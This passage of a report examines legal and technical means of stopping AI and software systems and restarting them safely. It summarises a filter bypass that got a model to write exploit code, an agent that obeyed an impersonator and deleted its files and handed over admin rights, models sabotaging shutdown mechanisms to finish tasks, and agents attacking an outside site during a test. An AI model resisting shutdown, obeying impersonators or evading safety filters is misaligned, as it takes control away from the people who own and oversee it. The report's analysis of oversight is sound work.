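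The machine coding adds uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. By Perez's statistics, they would have agreed in about 63% and 41% by chance alone. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain, because Perez has no measure of agreement for it. His rules also classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although screening for them reliably is not technically feasible. Giving that limitation more weight would move many informational cases into the technical category. The finding about agents doesn't depend much on this rule, but it is based on few cases, and the models often disagreed about how autonomous a system was.

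### What existing laws require

Perez's survey of forty laws, treaties, standards and company policies on AI suggests why authority to order a stop is often missing. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The other four mostly restrict a service or its use. The survey excludes laws on existing activities such as driving, so it does not count California's geofencing rule.

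Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used to manage road traffic and electricity supply. The company that supplies such a system must let human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

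The Act does not specify what evidence justifies pressing the stop button, what counts as a safe state, or who is liable if nobody presses it in time. A national authority can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the Act does not let the authority press the button. People outside the organisation have no access to it either. If a port's AI system caused a jam on the public road, the drivers stuck in it would have to persuade the port or a regulator to act.

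Under Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can order developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Anyone who receives such an order must comply unless they have good cause not to.

Korea's science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency could order a shutdown that a system cannot carry out. Every central agency has the power to order a shutdown, and no dedicated body coordinates its use. For example, the transport ministry might want to shut down a traffic system that the interior ministry needs for an evacuation. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into emergency shutdown but adds no power to halt a running system.

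Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

### The June 2026 export-control order

The United States had no law designed for stopping an AI model, so in June 2026 the government used export controls. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

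On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore withdrew both models from everyone.

The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations allow the department to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

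The files that make up a model fit these rules fairly well, but Fable's users never receive those files. They send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, and export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would extend the controls to cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

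Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that every other model it had tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

If Anthropic was right, the order prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. The government could reply that it had to act before anyone could be sure, since a successful cyberattack could do far more harm than a few weeks without Fable. That is a reasonable argument for a brief hold while experts test the claim, but it fails if other models offer the same capability. The public record does not show who was right, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the government disclosed no specific national-security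 finding that outsiders could check.

The order's effect was too broad, because it was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, including the defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5. Political hostility also made the government's motives harder to judge. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

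Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the department let the company restore Mythos 5 for a limited number of users (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

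Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress has since begun to consider one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites both the June order and the Hugging Face intrusion as reasons for the bill.

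The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* on Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

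The government would also have to verify that the company had obeyed, for example by audit or on-site inspection. Such verification would be stronger than the usual check on orders to delete AI models. Perez notes that when the Federal Trade Commission ordered two companies to delete face-recognition models, it relied on their sworn statements that they had done so.

The bill might not cover either of the cases its sponsors cite. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so OpenAI could claim the exclusion. The government could reasonably answer that Hugging Face's computers were never part of the test, but a court might have to decide. In the other case, in June 2026, the concern was that people might misuse Fable, not that the model was acting on its own. Under the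 bill, misuse would probably count only after it had caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

In another respect the definition is very broad, because an AI system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend would count as a loss of control, however little harm it causes. A scheduling agent that booked a few unwanted truck slots could technically qualify, though a proportionate response would be mild.

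The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and records only its introduction. Perez wrote in October that Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI. One opposing opinion article, in the Washington Examiner, is titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). A forged order is a real danger, and the draft does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine.

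### False orders

Polish railways used an emergency radio signal that made every train in range brake, so that a driver or signaller who saw a danger could halt nearby traffic at once. The signal carried no proof of who had sent it. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone transmitted it without authority near Szczecin and stopped about 20 trains. More false stops followed elsewhere in Poland that weekend, and police arrested two men in Białystok.

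Services near Szczecin resumed within hours and nobody was hurt, because the false order stopped the trains, which is a fairly safe state. The railways could have required proof of the sender's identity before a train stopped, but a driver whose radio failed the check might have been unable to warn an approaching train. Newer digital railway radios can identify the sender automatically, which makes false orders harder to send and adds no step for the driver.

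AI agents can also obey the wrong person. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents on a public messaging platform. A stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights. It had judged his identity mainly by his display name and the tone of the conversation.

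Shutting down could have been a tolerable mistake, because the owner could have restarted the agent. Deleting the files and handing over control were much worse, and neither was necessary for a stop. An emergency stop should therefore only halt the system, and deleting data or transferring control should require a separate, better-protected command.

Agents can also resist genuine orders. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and Perez cites a benchmark of more realistic situations in which the rate was about 16%. Even at that rate, software outside the agent should check who sent a stop order and then cut off the agent's access.

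According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Salesforce sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. Salesforce claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

### When to verify first

Verification prevents some false stops but also blocks some genuine ones, because people forget passwords and networks fail. Suppose a port receives *N* genuine stop orders a year, each of which avoids a loss *L*, and a check would wrongly block a share *q* of them. It also receives *F* false orders a year, each of which costs *C*. If the check catches all the false orders, it is worthwhile when

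$$FC > qNL$$

Suppose a port receives four genuine stop orders a year and its verification check wrongly blocks one in 20. If each blocked order leads to a $200,000 loss, the check costs the port an average of $40,000 a year. The port should let anyone press the stop button if the only false orders come from ten pranksters a year who each close the gate for five minutes, at a cost of $2,000 each time, because it would lose only $20,000. But even one false order a year would justify the check if it could shut the whole port for a day and cost $500,000.

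The number of false orders also depends on how the port receives them. A prankster who uses a wall button has to be there in person, may appear on camera, and can stop only one gate. Someone who learns to forge a radio or network message could stop every gate, repeatedly and from far away. Remote orders therefore need stronger checks than orders from local buttons, especially when they reach many machines.

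A port can combine the two approaches by making the first stop short. Anyone at the gate could hold traffic for five minutes, while only a duty manager with a verified account could extend the hold. Cutting off a whole company could require a second person to confirm. US air traffic control already handles ground stops in much the same way. This arrangement suits a port gate better than a chemical plant, where even a brief halt can be dangerous.

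Verification should also cover what the sender is authorized to stop. A police officer's credentials might be valid for clearing robotaxis from one street but not for shutting down the company's service across the country. The order should also include the time it was sent, so that the system can reject a genuine message that someone recorded and sent again a week later.

### Who pays for a needless stop

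Fining everyone who orders a needless stop would discourage people from ordering stops when they should. When a missed stop would do far more harm than a needless one, people should act even on weak evidence, so many stops will turn out to be needless. London's railway byelaws avoid this problem by penalising only those who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger can be fined for a prank but not for an honest mistake.

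An order to stop can cause losses for everyone who has to obey it. Under US court rules, a private party that asks for a preliminary injunction normally has to provide security, which the court can use to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrongful. The federal government is exempt, so a company that it stops by injunction can't rely on that security.

Orders from agencies can be costly too. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced it with another that had the same effect. According to Perez, drilling rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

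The AI Kill Switch Act does not compensate a company that receives a mistaken order, or the hospitals and businesses that use its models. An agency that had to pay full compensation from its own budget could become too reluctant to order a stop. Funding compensation through a levy on all operators would reduce that reluctance. For example, a port could collect a small fee on each truck and use the money to pay companies whose trucks it had held needlessly. Companies whose own faults caused a stop would receive nothing and could be charged for the delay to others.

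## Restarting after a stop

Restarting can cause further damage, even when the stop was necessary. Work has queued up, the original fault may still be there, and the systems that were waiting tend to resume at the same time.

Suppose work keeps arriving at rate λ during a stop of length *t*, and the system can handle μ. After the restart, the backlog takes this long to clear:

$$\frac{\lambda t}{\mu - \lambda}$$

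The formula gives a 19-hour backlog after a one-hour halt at the port gate when 95 trucks arrive an hour and the gate can handle 100. At 80 arrivals an hour, the backlog clears in four hours. The formula assumes that the gate works at full speed from the first minute and that no company sends the same truck twice. The second assumption often fails for software, because programs resend requests that get no answer.

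### The three-state software breaker

When one program depends on another, programmers often put a circuit breaker between them. The names of its states come from electrical wiring, so a closed breaker lets requests through and an open one blocks them.

A haulage company's program might book slots through the port's server, with a circuit breaker between them. While the breaker is closed, every request goes to the server and the breaker counts the failures. If enough failures occur within a set interval, the breaker opens and refuses all requests immediately, so the program doesn't wait for answers and the load on the server falls. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few test requests through. According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker closes after a specified number of consecutive successes, but a single failure opens it again.

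Suppose the failure threshold is five failures in 10 seconds, the waiting time is 30 seconds and the test quota is three successes.

| Time | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The server begins to fail | Closed |
| 12:00:08 | The fifth request fails | Open |
| 12:00:38 | The waiting time ends | Half-open |
| 12:00:39 | One test succeeds and the next fails | Open |
| 12:01:09 | The second waiting time ends | Half-open |
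| 12:01:10 | Three tests in a row succeed | Closed |

A circuit breaker that waits too briefly tests a server that is still restarting, while one that waits too long keeps customers out after the server has recovered. One of Microsoft's software libraries waits 5 seconds by default. The breaker does not repair the fault, and Microsoft notes that recovery depends on something outside the breaker, such as a restart of the failed component.

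The number of tests a server must pass before the breaker closes involves a similar tradeoff. A server that still fails one request in five has about a 50% chance of passing three tests in a row, which would close the breaker too early. Requiring ten in a row reduces that chance to 11%, but a healthy server must then pass seven more tests before customers can return.

Whatever quota a circuit breaker sets for test requests, those few requests can't show whether the server will cope with the hundreds that follow when the breaker closes. If 1,000 companies' breakers open at the same moment and all wait 30 seconds, their first test requests will also arrive together.

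### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

A stop that ends when a measurement improves should have a reset threshold below its trip threshold. Suppose 120 trucks an hour arrive at a port gate that can handle 100, and the port sends new arrivals to another terminal once 20 are waiting. The queue grows by one truck every 3 minutes while the port accepts arrivals and shrinks by one every 36 seconds while it diverts them.

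If the port reopens as soon as the queue falls below 20 trucks, it has to close again three minutes later and closes about 17 times an hour. If it waits until the queue falls to ten, it stays open for 30 minutes at a time and closes for six. Either way, it turns away 20 trucks an hour, because the gate always has trucks to serve. Waiting until the queue was empty would be worse, because the gate would stand idle until the next trucks arrived.

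Rapid switching can also happen because stopping is faster than starting. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. Its servers sent regular signals to show that they were working. When a server missed a signal, management software put it to sleep and woke another. After some servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their signals. The software put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. The replacements then had too much work and missed their signals too. The cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

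Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose delaying the order to sleep. If a server takes 60 seconds to wake and the software waits 10 seconds for a missing signal, the delay must exceed 70 seconds so that all the replacements are awake before any busy server goes to sleep. They proved that this design stabilizes, but the proof assumes that the overload ends as soon as enough servers are awake.

### Retry storms and metastable failure

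*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines failures in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. It gives the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task reduces the server's capacity to 600, so requests start to time out. The programs that sent them try again, which raises the load to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and programs keep resending them.

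This is a retry storm, the most common form of metastable failure, a term coined by Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Brooker (2021) thought the paper overstated its novelty, since control engineers and others already knew this kind of problem well. The internet's congestion collapse of 1986, when computers retransmitted packets that were merely late, seems to have been an early case.

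Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, mostly by reading public incident reports. The failures included at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use judgement to classify the incidents.

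The researchers also caused such failures deliberately. In one experiment, a database handled about 6,200 requests a second, and the program using it retried each request up to four times if it got no answer within three seconds. When they cut the main server's processing power by 80% for 10 seconds, the database did not recover during the run, which lasted more than eight minutes. Attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful ones fell to about 600. When the cut lasted 9 seconds, the database recovered by itself. It also recovered from the 10-second cut when its normal load was about 30% lower.

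Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a system can't get stuck in this way:

$$L < \frac{C}{w}$$

Here L is the normal load, C is the normal capacity, and *w* is the largest factor by which feedback can raise the ratio of load to capacity. If programs retry at most twice and retries are the only feedback, one request can become three, so *w* is 3. A server that can handle 1,000 requests a second is then safe with a normal load below 333 requests a second. Most operators run well above this limit because idle capacity is expensive.

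For the same reason, reducing traffic to its usual level may not end a metastable failure. In an example from Charapko (2024), who worked on both studies, a system can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Once the failure begins, the system recovers only if the load from users falls below 500.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025, a software fault deleted the network addresses that other programs used to reach DynamoDB, an AWS database, in Northern Virginia. AWS gives its account in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*. Engineers restored the addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but AWS then needed more than 11 hours before it could start new virtual servers normally. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy.

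AWS's management software can start virtual servers on a physical machine only if it holds a current lease on that machine, which it keeps by checking the machine every few minutes. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the software tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many leases that its attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued new ones. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

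At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the management software. The restarts emptied those machines' queues, and the software had regained all its leases by 5:28. A second system, which connects new virtual servers to the network, then developed a backlog that did not clear until 10:36. Engineers started relaxing the limits at 11:23, and new virtual servers were starting normally by 1:50 p.m. Some other AWS services did not recover until about 2:20 p.m., and the last affected database clusters recovered early the next morning.

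During the recovery, an automatic safeguard made the outage worse. AWS's load balancers, which share out requests among servers, stop using any server that fails a health check. Some new servers went into service before their network connections were ready, so the checks alternated between failing and passing, and the system kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back. This work overloaded the checking system and set off a larger automatic removal of capacity. Engineers switched off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors, and switched it back on at 2:09 p.m. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can automatically remove when health checks fail.

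### Bringing work back gradually

The simplest remedy is to make programs wait for different lengths of time. If 1,000 programs lose contact with a server at the same time and each retries after exactly 10 seconds, the server receives 1,000 requests at once. If each picks a random delay of up to 10 seconds, the server receives about 100 a second.

The delays should also grow with each retry. A program that waits 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on makes five retries in the first minute, compared with 60 if it retries every second. But it may still be waiting half a minute after the server has recovered. In a model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, the server wasted much of its time during a retry storm on retries of requests it had already answered. Growing delays ended the storm, and so did having the server answer original requests before retries, which avoids the extra wait.

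A server can also limit the number of requests it admits to its queue. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received five. They raised the load to 15 a second for ten minutes. The server recovered after the surge when its queue could hold 35 requests, but not when it could hold 150.

The likely reason is that programs in the simulation gave up on a request after five seconds. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the server spends its time on requests that the programs have already abandoned. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds. The shorter queue turns more requests away, but the server can answer the ones it accepts before the programs give up. AWS is now improving its own limits by basing them on queue length.

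**Returning in waves** tests a system under increasing load and can reveal faults that a few test requests would miss. In Charapko's example, the operator could admit 400 requests a second until the backlog cleared, then 550, then 750. Each step has to last long enough for faults to appear. Waymo returned its cars to their depots in waves during the San Francisco power cut, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group before Fable 5 returned worldwide.

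### What should end a stop

| What ends the stop | Example | Risk of restarting too early | Risk of restarting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | A 15-minute trading halt | The cause may still be there | Everyone waits the full time even if the trouble ends sooner |
| Measurement | A gate that reopens when ten trucks are left | The reading may be normal only because activity has stopped | A broken sensor can keep the gate shut |
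| Successful trial | A half-open software breaker | A small trial may miss faults that appear under heavy load | A healthy system may fail a strict trial by chance |
| Proof to an authority | California's freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars | The operator may present only favourable evidence | The authority may have no reason to hurry |

A measurement can be especially misleading if the stopped machines caused the problem. After a breaker cuts off traffic, the network shows no congestion, even if nobody has fixed the program that sent the traffic. A trial restart is more informative for such faults. Some stops combine restart conditions. For example, a stock exchange may wait a set time and then hold a reopening auction.

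Proving that a rare fault is gone takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a robotaxi company's cars wrongly enter one freeway construction zone in 100. If the company fixes nothing, its cars still have a 37% chance of passing 100 zones in a row without a mistake. That chance falls to 5% at about 300 zones. When an authority asks for proof without publicly giving a number, as California has done with Waymo, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the test is too easy or too strict.

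The cost rule for triggers also applies to restarting. If an unnecessary extra day of closure would do 1 unit of harm and restarting with the fault still present would do 9, the port should reopen once the chance that the fault remains falls below 10%. An official who would be blamed for a bad restart but loses nothing from the closure has a threshold close to zero and will keep asking for more evidence. An operator tends to restart too soon, because it bears the losses from the closure but not all of the harm from a bad restart.

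Some stops last too long even without an overcautious official. Most of the data centres that left Virginia's grid in 2024 stayed off it for hours because somebody had to reconnect them by hand, and running on backup power cost their owners little. Software breakers can also stay open too long. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern*, a guide for programmers, says that later failures should not keep extending the waiting time, because a steady trickle of failed requests could then keep the breaker open forever. It also recommends letting administrators open or close the breaker manually.

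When officials order a stop and then take no further action, the rules determine whether it ends or continues. In California, a geofencing message expires if no official extends it, and the robotaxis can return. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a model would stay switched off if officials didn't respond to the company's request for reconsideration.

Automatic expiry suits stops that respond to a temporary event, such as a street fire. It would be dangerous for a fault that lasts until somebody repairs it, such as cars driving into work zones. In that case the stop should continue until the company proves that its repair works, but the authority can publish the test in advance and set itself a deadline for judging the results.
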